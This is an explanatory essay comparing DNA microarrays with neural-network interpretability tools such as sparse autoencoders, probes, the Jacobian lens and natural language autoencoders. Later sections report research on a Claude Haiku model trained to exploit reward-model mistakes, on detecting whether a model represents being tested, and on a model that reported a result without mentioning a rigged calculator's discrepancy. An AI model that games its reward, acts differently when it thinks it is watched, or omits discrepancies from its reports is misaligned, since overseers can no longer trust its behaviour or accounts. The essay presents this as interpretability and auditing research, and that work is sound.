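# Reading thousands of neural-network features at once: lessons from DNA microarrays

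## What a microarray measures and what a network feature is

A DNA microarray is a small glass slide or chip with known DNA fragments attached at fixed positions. *Microarray Technology*, a glossary page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, puts the number of fragments at thousands to millions. A laboratory bathes the slide in material from a biological sample, and strands in the sample stick to their matches on the slide. The brightness at each position then indicates roughly how active one gene was. Before microarrays arrived in the mid-1990s, biologists measured the activity of a few genes at a time and had to guess in advance which ones mattered.

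Since about 2023, researchers who study artificial neural networks have had a similar tool. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic whose settings are learned from data. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. The tool is software that scores these numbers against thousands of learned patterns at once and produces a profile of which patterns are present and how strongly. Biologists spent years learning how such profiles mislead people. How much of their experience applies to neural networks depends on how closely each part of the tool matches its counterpart in a microarray.

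### Genes, messenger RNA and binding

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. To make a protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), a single strand that carries the same information, and then builds the protein from that copy. Biologists say a cell expresses a gene when it makes mRNA from it.

With few exceptions, every cell in a body carries the same genes. A liver cell differs from a nerve cell in which genes it expresses and how strongly. *Microarrays*, a beginner's guide from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), compares the control of expression to both an "on/off switch" and a "volume control". The second comparison matters for measurement because the amount of each mRNA is informative, as well as its presence.

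mRNA amounts describe the cell's state only indirectly, because proteins carry out most of the cell's functions and cells also regulate proteins by other means. DeRisi, Iyer and Brown (1997) concede this in *Exploring the Metabolic and Genetic Control of Gene Expression*, but argue that virtually all differences in cell type or state go along with changes in the mRNA levels of many genes. They also give a practical reason for measuring mRNA, which probably mattered as much. To measure a particular gene's mRNA, the only specific reagent a laboratory needs is a piece of DNA with that gene's sequence.

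Such a piece of DNA works as a detector because of how strands pair. A DNA strand is a chain of four chemical units, A, T, G and C. A pairs with T, and G pairs with C (in RNA, a unit called U replaces T and also pairs with A). In NCBI's example, the sequence GTCCTA has the complement CAGGAT. Two long strands that match along their whole length bind firmly, while strands that match only in patches tend to separate in heat or in weak salt solution. This binding of complementary strands is called hybridisation, and microarrays depend on it for two reasons. A biologist who knows a strand's sequence can work out what it should bind before running any experiment. Also, all the strands in a mixture can bind at the same time, so a slide with ten thousand detectors takes no longer to react than a slide with ten.

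### A two-colour experiment, step by step

Kostic, Francois and colleagues (2008), in *Oligonucleotide and DNA Microarrays*, trace the first microarray studies to 1995, when Mark Schena and colleagues at Stanford University printed DNA from 45 genes of thale cress, a small flowering plant, onto glass, along with three control sequences from other organisms. Expression of 27 of the 45 genes differed more than fivefold between root and leaf. Two years later DeRisi and colleagues, also at Stanford, printed about 6,400 sequences, covering virtually every gene of baker's yeast. Biologists could then ask different kinds of questions, because they no longer had to choose which genes to measure.

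Yeast in a sugary liquid first ferments the sugar into alcohol. When the sugar runs out, the cells switch to living on the alcohol, which requires oxygen and a different set of enzymes. In the yeast experiment, DeRisi and colleagues wanted to see which genes changed their activity during this switch.

The researchers began by making many copies of the DNA of each gene. A robot then put a tiny drop of each gene's DNA onto coated glass slides, within a square 18 millimetres on a side. It printed 110 slides in a batch. Each drop left a spot, which is one position that carries many copies of one known strand. The spots' appearance doesn't show which genes they hold, so the researchers identified them from a record of where the robot had put each strand.

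The researchers took cells from the culture seven times, two hours apart, and extracted the mRNA. An enzyme copied the mRNA back into DNA. Some of the building blocks carried a fluorescent dye, so the copies glowed under a laser. The researchers labeled DNA from the first harvest with a green dye, Cy3, and used it as the reference throughout. They labeled DNA from each harvest in turn with a red dye, Cy5.

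The researchers mixed the red and green samples, spread the mixture over the array under a cover slip and left it at 62°C for 8 to 12 hours to hybridise. Red and green copies of the same gene competed for the same spot. Two short washes, the second in a much weaker salt solution, then removed unbound and loosely bound strands.

Last, a scanner lit the array with a laser and recorded the red and green light from every spot. A spot was red if its gene had become more active since the first harvest, green if the gene had become less active, and yellow, the mixture of the two colours, if the gene's activity had hardly changed. A spot stayed black if neither sample contained the strand.

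The number that the researchers keep is the ratio of red to green, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that spot *i* gives off red light R_i = k_i x_i and green light G_i = k_i y_i, where x_i and y_i are the amounts of that gene's copies in the two samples. The factor k_i stands for everything peculiar to the spot, such as how much DNA the robot left there and how tightly that sequence binds. Nobody knows k_i, but it cancels:

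R_i / G_i = x_i / y_i

If a spot gives 8,000 units of red light and 2,000 of green, the later sample has four times as much of that mRNA as the reference. Researchers usually take the logarithm to base 2, so that a fourfold rise becomes +2 and a fourfold fall becomes −2. The cancellation works only if strands from both samples bind to the spot equally well, as *Strong position-dependent effects of sequence mismatches on signal ratios* explains. It also requires the two dyes to be equally bright. They are not, so laboratories correct for the difference by normalising the ratios. Since k_i differs from spot to spot, the ratios show how each gene's activity differs between the two samples, but not whether one gene is more active than another within the same sample.

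Between the first two harvests, with sugar still plentiful, only 19 yeast genes, about 0.3 percent of the total, changed by a factor of two or more. As the sugar ran out, about 710 genes at least doubled their mRNA and about 1,030 fell to half or less. Roughly half of the genes that changed had no known function at the time, so a biologist choosing candidates by hand would have had no reason to pick them. DeRisi and colleagues also measured one of the comparisons twice on separate arrays, and the two ratios agreed to within a factor of two for more than 95 percent of the genes. That is respectable for a new method, but 5 percent of 6,400 genes is 320, and a factor of two was also the smallest change they counted as a response.

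A one-colour chip, the kind Affymetrix sells, takes a single labelled sample and gives a brightness for each position. To compare two samples, a laboratory runs two chips, so any difference between the chips themselves affects the comparison.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called an activation. A neuron is a single unit of the network and contributes one number.

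A single neuron usually doesn't stand for one thing, so a researcher can't read neurons the way a biologist reads the spots on a microarray slide. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the common obstacle, polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A high value on such a neuron doesn't show which of those concepts was in the input.

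Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. They often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. In practice, a direction is another list of numbers, the same length as the activation. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result, called the dot product, is large when the activation points in the same direction as the feature, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

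A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a 1,000-dimensional space for only 1,000. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, and that this works because only a few features are present at any one time.

A network can represent three features with only two numbers by giving them directions in a plane. If the directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. When the input contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When the input contains the first two features, both at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative reading to zero still identifies the right features, but at half their true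 strength, because features that occur together lower each other's readings.

Real networks have far more dimensions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied Geneformer, a network that works on gene-activity data from single cells and treats genes as its tokens. Its activations have 1,152 numbers. For each of the 18 layers, the study fitted 4,608 directions, four times as many as could be mutually perpendicular. They still overlapped little. The average cosine between two directions, ignoring sign, was between 0.033 and 0.040, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Random directions would average about 0.024, so the fitted ones overlap only slightly more than chance.

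The paper calls this "massive superposition", but the count alone does not show it, because the researchers chose the number 4,608 themselves. Their attempt to match the directions with known biology gives better support. Of the 82,525 directions that were ever active across all the layers, 43,241 had a statistically significant link to at least one entry in five biological databases. That is about twice the total number of dimensions (18 times 1,152, or 20,736). The figure is only suggestive, because several directions may correspond to the same piece of biology.

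### Sparse autoencoders and trained probes

The tool that produced those directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two equations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation. The first equation, the encoder, takes the dot product of h with each row of the table W_enc, adds a constant from b_enc, and applies σ, a function that removes negative values and sets most entries to zero. The result, z, has one number for each direction the SAE has learned. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each column of W_dec by its number in z, then adds the results and a constant, b_dec, to give ĥ, an approximation of the original activation.

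One entry of this scheme, with its direction and its value in z, is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The equations do not determine whether a latent matches a real feature of the network. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and allowed 64 to be active at a time.

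Training adjusts the tables to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small, but it must also keep the number of active latents low. One method adds a penalty that grows with the values in z. In another, the TopK SAE, σ keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero.

In a toy example of both equations, the activation is h = (3, 4, 1) and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). These directions are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, the constants are zero, and σ keeps only the largest value. The dot products of h with the four directions are 3, 4, 1 and 5 (the last is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4), so z = (0, 0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies the fourth direction by 5 and gets ĥ = (3, 4, 0), which differs from h only by 1 in the third place. One latent has replaced three numbers with a small loss of accuracy. Before σ removed them,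 the first two latents had values of 3 and 4, which came entirely from their overlap with the fourth direction.

An SAE learns without labels. Nobody specifies what the latents should stand for, and a researcher has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. A trained probe starts from the other end. The researcher picks a property, collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, records the activations for both, and fits a small classifier to tell them apart. The usual choice is linear: a list of weights w and a constant b such that

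p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Suppose that fitting a probe for French text gave w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −1. For the activation (3, 4, 1) the sum in the exponent is 3 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 2, and p is about 0.88, so the probe classes the text as French. For the activation (1, 4, 0) the sum is 1 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −2, and p is about 0.12. One trained probe detects one property, and a researcher who wants a thousand properties needs a thousand sets of labels.

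The word "probe" has different meanings in the two fields. On a microarray it now usually means the strand fixed to the glass, which has a known sequence and is used to examine unknown samples. In work on neural networks it means a classifier that a researcher has fitted to samples with known labels. Microarray researchers have also used "probe" for the free strand from the sample. Kostic and colleagues recount that this confusion led to a proposal in 1999 to reserve "probe" for the fixed strand and "target" for the free one. NCBI reverses these terms, calling the labelled material from the sample "mobile probes" and the DNA on the slide the target, and DeRisi and colleagues also called their dyed samples probes. The terms "array probe", for the strand on the glass, and "trained probe", for the classifier, avoid the problem. "Feature" is ambiguous too, because *A model of binding on DNA microarrays*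 gives it as another name for a spot on the array.

### Matching the parts

The parts of the two instruments pair naturally as follows. These pairings are an interpretation, and neither field treats them as established.

| Microarray | Neural network | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | Latent | One detector among thousands, which yields one number |
| Labelled sample | Text that the network processes | The material under examination |
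| Ratio of the two dyes | Difference in a latent's value between two conditions | A change relative to a reference |
| Sequence of the array probe | Learned direction | Whatever makes the detector respond to one thing and not another |

The first pair is a close match. The second needs more care, because a yeast sample pools the mRNA of many cells into one reading per gene, whereas a text gives a separate reading for every token, and the researcher has to choose how to combine them. The third pair uses a difference instead of a ratio because most latents are exactly zero most of the time, and a ratio would often require dividing by zero.

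The analogy is weakest for the last pair, the array probe and the learned direction. An array probe's sequence determines, by base pairing, which strand should bind to it, and a biologist can look up that strand's gene. A learned direction determines only a dot product, and no similar rule connects its numbers to a property of the text. A researcher has to infer the property from examples that score highly, and the direction may not reappear when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start. Trained probes are somewhat closer to array probes because the researcher chooses the target in advance. But their weights still come from the training examples, so a probe meant to detect French may have learned to detect cooking if most of the French texts were recipes.

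## How thousands of detectors read one pass, and what they leave unread

All the spots on a microarray can react at once because every strand in the sample can drift to every spot. The latents of a sparse autoencoder can also be computed together, since their dot products fit into a single matrix multiplication, the encoder table W_enc times the activation. Trained probes work the same way once a researcher stacks their weights into a table. Chips for neural networks mostly do this kind of multiplication anyway, so a large panel adds less work than its size suggests.

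### What a reading costs

Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, has about 8 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 numbers each. If a researcher fits a dictionary of 131,072 latents to one layer, each latent needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions for every token:

2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion operations

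The model needs about two operations per parameter for every token, or 16 billion, so the reading adds roughly 7 percent. The share is a little lower on long texts, because some of the model's computation grows with text length. Rebuilding the activation adds very little, because if only 64 latents are active, the decoder uses 64 columns and needs about half a million operations. A thousand trained linear probes need about 8 million operations, or 0.05 percent of the model's computation.

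These figures are for one layer. Dictionaries of the same size on all 32 layers would need about 34 billion operations per token, twice as many as the model itself uses, and their encoders alone would hold 17 billion numbers. A researcher who wants a large panel therefore still has to choose where in the network to put it.

A microarray scan is noisy, as the repeated yeast comparison showed, but a computer that repeats the same multiplication on the same activation gets the same numbers, apart from rounding differences in the last digits. The researcher can also run the same text again later with a better dictionary, whereas the yeast experiment used up its RNA.

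Putting the same RNA on three arrays shows a biologist how noisy the instrument is, but running the same text through a network three times adds no information. The uncertainty about a network comes from the choice of texts and from what each detector responds to. Readings from ten thousand news articles give an exact profile of those articles, but only a guess about how the network handles medical questions.

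### Panels that come with names

The network's own neurons are the panel that needs the least computation, because the network has already computed their values. Some researchers argue that neurons are easier to interpret than is commonly thought. An SAE needs extra computation but provides many more detectors, which, like neurons, come without labels.

A trained probe is named from the start for the concept it is trained to detect. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took short passages from old books as templates and had a language model write two new passages with the same structure, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't. In one pair, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs the followers to see something.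 Because the two passages are so alike in form, a probe can't tell them apart by sentence structure. The researchers then used a second prompt to have the language model check every label, and kept only the pairs whose labels came out opposite.

They then trained a linear probe on every layer of seven open models. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was well above the 50 percent expected from guessing at every layer except the first stage, where the network has not yet combined the tokens and a probe should fail. They could also shrink the probes to fewer than 80 numbers without losing much accuracy, which suggests that the concept was already in the activations and not computed by the probes. They also ran the probes word by word through longer texts. In one story, the output of the ambition probe rose above 0.5 when the words implied ambition and fell back when the story moved on.

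Abdelwahab and colleagues object to SAEs because nobody can decide in advance which concepts an SAE will detect. This is a fair complaint, particularly for someone who wants to monitor a model for a specific danger. But they needed about 46,000 checked examples for four concepts, and at that rate a thousand concepts would need over 11 million. The examples can be reused on any model, so the work is done only once per concept, but somebody must still think of each concept first.

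### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is a panel of thousands of labeled detectors, with one per layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each detector's label is its token.

After the last layer, a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to score every token as a candidate for the next word. Researchers can also apply W_U to an earlier layer, which is called the logit lens. This works fairly well near the end of the network but poorly further back, because the remaining layers would still have changed the activation a good deal. The Jacobian lens accounts for those layers by estimating what they do on average before it applies W_U.

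If one entry of an activation at layer ℓ changes very slightly, every entry of the final activation shifts by some small amount in proportion. The table of all these rates of change is called the Jacobian. It is linear even though the layers are not, because over a small enough step any smooth curve looks straight. A Jacobian from a single prompt, however, mixes what a direction usually leads to with what it happens to lead to in that prompt. The researchers therefore averaged over a thousand prompts and, within each prompt, over every pair of a token position t and a position t′ at or after it:

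J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average of many tables is one table of the same size, so each layer ends up with a single linear map. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Suppose that activations had only two entries and that two prompts gave the Jacobians

(1 2; 0 1) and (1 0; 0 1)

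with a semicolon between rows. The average is (1 1; 0 1). If the row of W_U for the token "soccer" is (1, 0), the lens's direction for "soccer" at this layer is (1, 0) times the average, which is (1, 1). An activation of (2, 3) then scores 5 before rescaling. The logit lens would use (1, 0) directly and give a score of 2, because it ignores the second entry, which on average will turn into "soccer" later in the network.

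For a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, reading every detector takes about as much compute as reading the SAE above. A researcher who cares about only a few hundred words can calculate those words' directions once and use them like trained probes, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

The averaging includes later positions, so the lens also responds to words the model might say later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token across a range of layers was "orange", though neither the copied sentence nor the output had anything to do with fruit.

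The lens has detectors only for single tokens, but many concepts need several. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is mostly noise. It can also miss a property that the model is using. When the researchers gave the model a passage about past events and asked for the next word, the model's answer fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. "Past" did appear over the same passage when they asked when the events took place. A word's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the property.

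In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position equal weight in the average, although some positions contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mainly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The new version also replaces ordinary derivatives with rules from layerwise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its causes, and filters out tokens that show up spuriously. The J++ lens is still one linear map per layer, so using it takes no more compute than using the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the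 result like preliminary work from a lab meeting.

### What a fixed list leaves out

All of these panels share a limitation with the microarray, which can detect only the sequences that somebody put on it. This hardly mattered for yeast in 1997, because the array covered virtually every gene. Human cells are harder to cover because one gene can produce several versions of its mRNA, and the cells also make a great deal of RNA that doesn't code for protein.

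RNA sequencing (RNA-seq), which emerged in the mid-2000s, doesn't use a slide. A laboratory breaks the RNA into fragments and copies them into DNA, and a machine reads the letters of millions of fragments. Software then finds where in the genome each fragment came from and counts the fragments for each gene. In *RNA-seq*, Marioni, Mason, Mane and colleagues (2008) compared sequencing with arrays on RNA from liver and kidney. The array picked out 8,113 genes whose activity differed between the organs. The number that sequencing could pick out depended on how much of the machine's capacity they gave each sample, so a laboratory can increase sensitivity by reading more fragments.

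Counting also eases the problem of the unknown factor k_i, which keeps an array from showing whether one gene is more active than another in the same sample. *Estimating accuracy of RNA-Seq and microarrays with proteomics* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2009) checked both methods against independent protein measurements and found that sequencing gave the better estimate of absolute levels.

Sequencing has since become the standard method, but its practical advantage over microarrays depends on the question. Gao, Yourick and colleagues (2025), in *An updated comparison of microarray and RNA-seq for concentration response transcriptomic study*, used both methods on the same RNA from liver cells exposed to two compounds from cannabis. The array covered 19,866 genes in a standard catalogue and sequencing covered 25,317. Most of the difference was RNA that doesn't code for protein. Yet both methods identified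 the same biological processes and similar doses at which the cells began to respond.

The additional genes also brought noise. For one of the compounds, the first principal component, the single direction along which a set of measurements varies most, followed the dose closely. It accounted for 61 percent of the variance in the array data but only 30 percent in the sequencing data. Gao and colleagues suspect that much of the extra RNA didn't respond to the compound. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* (2023) argues that the influential comparisons used outdated arrays and gave people a false impression of the technology. It adds that a modern array produces a 70-megabyte file per sample, while sequencing produces gigabytes.

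Sequencing still depends on a list, but only after the fragments have been read. In the cannabis experiment, about a quarter of the usable fragments matched nothing in the reference genome, so the software left them out of the counts. The laboratory kept those fragments on file and can search them again when the reference improves. Similarly, if a neural network's feature dictionary lacks a feature, the researcher can train another SAE or a probe and read the same texts again.

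The manufacturer of an array knows which genes it left out, but nobody has a list of the features that an SAE lacks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In one test, where all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, which would normally be considered reasonably good. Yet one of those three, BatchTopK, had found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found almost all of them. In a more realistic test, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other types found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones.

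This bias arises because an SAE is trained to reduce average error, and a feature that appears once in a million tokens hardly affects the average. It is a serious problem for anyone using the panel to look for rare, dangerous behaviour.

The training text also affects how much an SAE captures. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of general-purpose SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. Biologists similarly printed arrays for one organism or one disease, but they chose the sequences themselves, while a researcher training an SAE chooses the text and hopes that training produces the right latents.

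### How much of the activation an SAE misses

Even without a list of missing features, a researcher can measure how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. Some researchers call this remainder "dark matter". The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

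A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed in November that this number can be very misleading. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at a few positions, largely regardless of what the text is about. These values are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the measure splits into two parts:

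FVU = w × FVU along that direction + (1 − w) × FVU for everything else

An SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the measured error. Errors in the other directions also add little, because those directions hold so little of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they hold only about 0.11 percent of it, but that includes nearly everything a researcher would want to read. The SAE missed 33 percent of this remainder, which is less than 0.04 percent of the total variance, so the standard score was still 99.96 percent of variance explained.

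In all the models that Delisle and Tan measured, standard SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12 and 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the missing share in Qwen from 33 to about 22 percent, but the improvement was under 5 percent in the other models they tried. Their dictionaries were small, with only four latents per dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger dictionaries trained on more data should do better.

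They probably won't close the gap entirely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes one attempt to fit a curve to SAE error, in which the best fit was a falling curve plus a constant whose origin is still unknown. The review also warns against comparing dark matter figures from different publications, because some measure variance, some measure paths through the network, and some count the prompts for which an explanation satisfied a judge.

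Variance is also a poor guide to importance, as experiments with the Jacobian lens show. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part that the lens's directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and swapped its choice for another item, using one part at a time and scaling both to the same strength. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials with the first part, compared with 5 percent with the remainder. So the third of the variance that an SAE misses might contain almost nothing relevant to a given question, or most of what matters, and a researcher can't tell which from the percentage.

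### Readouts in plain language

If the fixed list is the problem, one option is not to use one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

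An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the squared error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training adjusts the reconstructor's parameters directly to reduce the error. The verbaliser chooses discrete words, so the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller error more likely.

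Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, because their original training never included an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on another Claude model's summaries of texts. After this step alone, the two parts explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60 and 80 percent. These numbers aren't comparable with those for SAEs above, because the researchers first scaled every activation to the same length.

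The training objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes and don't rely on individual statements. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind probably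 won't reduce it.

Their most useful test was an audit in which AI agents had to find the root cause of a model's odd behaviour. Other researchers had trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit the mistakes of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The Haiku model had learned about these mistakes from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, and one of its resulting habits was to put chocolate in recipes. Some agents had an NLA and others had an SAE, both trained on general text without the invented documents.

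Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In successful runs, the agent typically got the model to show one of its habits and then found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which is an example of the missing-feature problem.

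The comparison somewhat favored the NLA because it began as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters, unlike the SAE's, already held some knowledge of the invented documents. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. An NLA has no fixed list of concepts, but it reads only one layer at a time, and when the researchers trained one on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions never mentioned reward models.

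The method also takes a lot of compute. A description takes about 500 tokens, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, reading a single activation takes about 8 trillion operations, roughly 7,500 times as many as scoring 131,072 latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Activation oracles and their blind spots

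A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language the text is in. A researcher can ask it anything, but its answers depend on what it learned in training.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked them for the secret word. One would expect an oracle trained on a "leaf" copy to read the "leaf" copy best.

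Oracles trained on a copy with the same secret did worst. When reading copies that had trained only on the game and gave clues freely, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the right word 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35 percent for those trained on a copy with the same secret. Even when Bersia and Gaintseva accepted closely related words, the last group reached only 51 percent. The gaps were smaller for copies that refused to discuss the secret at all, which were harder for every oracle to read.

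A linear probe could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle lost it somewhere in its middle to late layers, before it answered. This is possibly because the secret was present in all of the oracle's training examples, so it never helped to tell one answer from another and the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiment doesn't settle this. An SAE latent or a linear probe can also be wrong, but it is a single dot product, so it has no later stage where a signal it has picked up can get lost.

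### Why free text is hard to count

A panel measures the same latents for every text, so a researcher can subtract one list of numbers from another, average a thousand of them, or count how often latent 5,012 was above zero. A zero also shows that the latent was inactive. If a verbaliser's description doesn't mention French, by contrast, the network may not have represented French, or the verbaliser may have run out of space or given priority to something else. The verbaliser also picks its words partly at random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions. Oracles have a similar weakness. Their scores changed by as much as 10 percentage points when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions.

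Researchers have to turn free text back into categories before they can count anything in it, and their choices affect the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was taking a test. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe each one, and had another language model judge whether the description referred to a test. A response counted if any of its 50 descriptions did. More than 5 percent of responses counted in 10 of 16 test sets, compared with 4 percent in ordinary coding sessions.

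The rule makes small errors add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5 percent of responses would count by mistake, or almost 10 percent with 100 tokens per response. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and use the results only to compare one set of texts with another.

The two approaches work better together. In another investigation, the same researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and had then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with SAE-style features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 had been active since the model first read the problem.

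## When a detector responds to the wrong thing

A bright spot on a microarray should mean that one particular gene is active. But strands that only resemble the target can also bind, and the scanner records their light too. Biologists call this cross-hybridisation. It is most likely between genes that descend from a common ancestor, because they often share long stretches of sequence.

Manufacturers choose array probes that match as few sequences as possible besides their targets. Uva and de Rinaldis (2008) point out in *CrossHybDetector* that some cross-hybridisation is still likely with so many probes on one slide. It can create false results and hide real ones. Suppose a spot gets 400 units of light from its own gene and 600 from a related gene. If the first gene's activity falls to a quarter and the other's stays the same, the total drops from 1,000 to 700, so a 75% drop looks like a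 30% drop. The two-colour ratio doesn't correct this, because it cancels only factors that multiply the light, and cross-hybridisation adds to it.

### Mismatch controls

Affymetrix built a control for this into its chips. Its array probes are 25 bases (DNA letters) long. The company placed a "mismatch" probe, which differed only in the middle base, next to each "perfect match" probe. The wrong base was supposed to keep the true target from binding well, while strands that bind loosely would stick to both probes about equally. The mismatch would then measure only the stray binding, and software could subtract it. Each gene had 16 to 20 such pairs, and the company's original software averaged the differences after removing outliers.

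In *Exploration, normalization, and summaries of high density oligonucleotide array probe level data*, Irizarry, Hobbs and colleagues (2003) found that the mismatch was brighter than the perfect match in about a third of the pairs. Subtracting the mismatch would give a negative amount of mRNA for those pairs. They also examined chips to which a laboratory had added RNA fragments in known concentrations. The mismatch readings rose with the concentration, so the mismatches were picking up the true target as well as the stray strands.

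Subtracting such a control removes part of the signal and adds noise. Suppose the perfect match reads 1,200, of which 1,000 is signal, and the mismatch reads 600, of which 400 is signal. The difference is 600, so 40 percent of the signal is gone. If each reading has an independent random error of about 100, the difference has an error of √(100² + 100²), or about 141. Dividing one reading by the other was no better. In the experiment with known concentrations, the ratio could not distinguish 25 units from 150.

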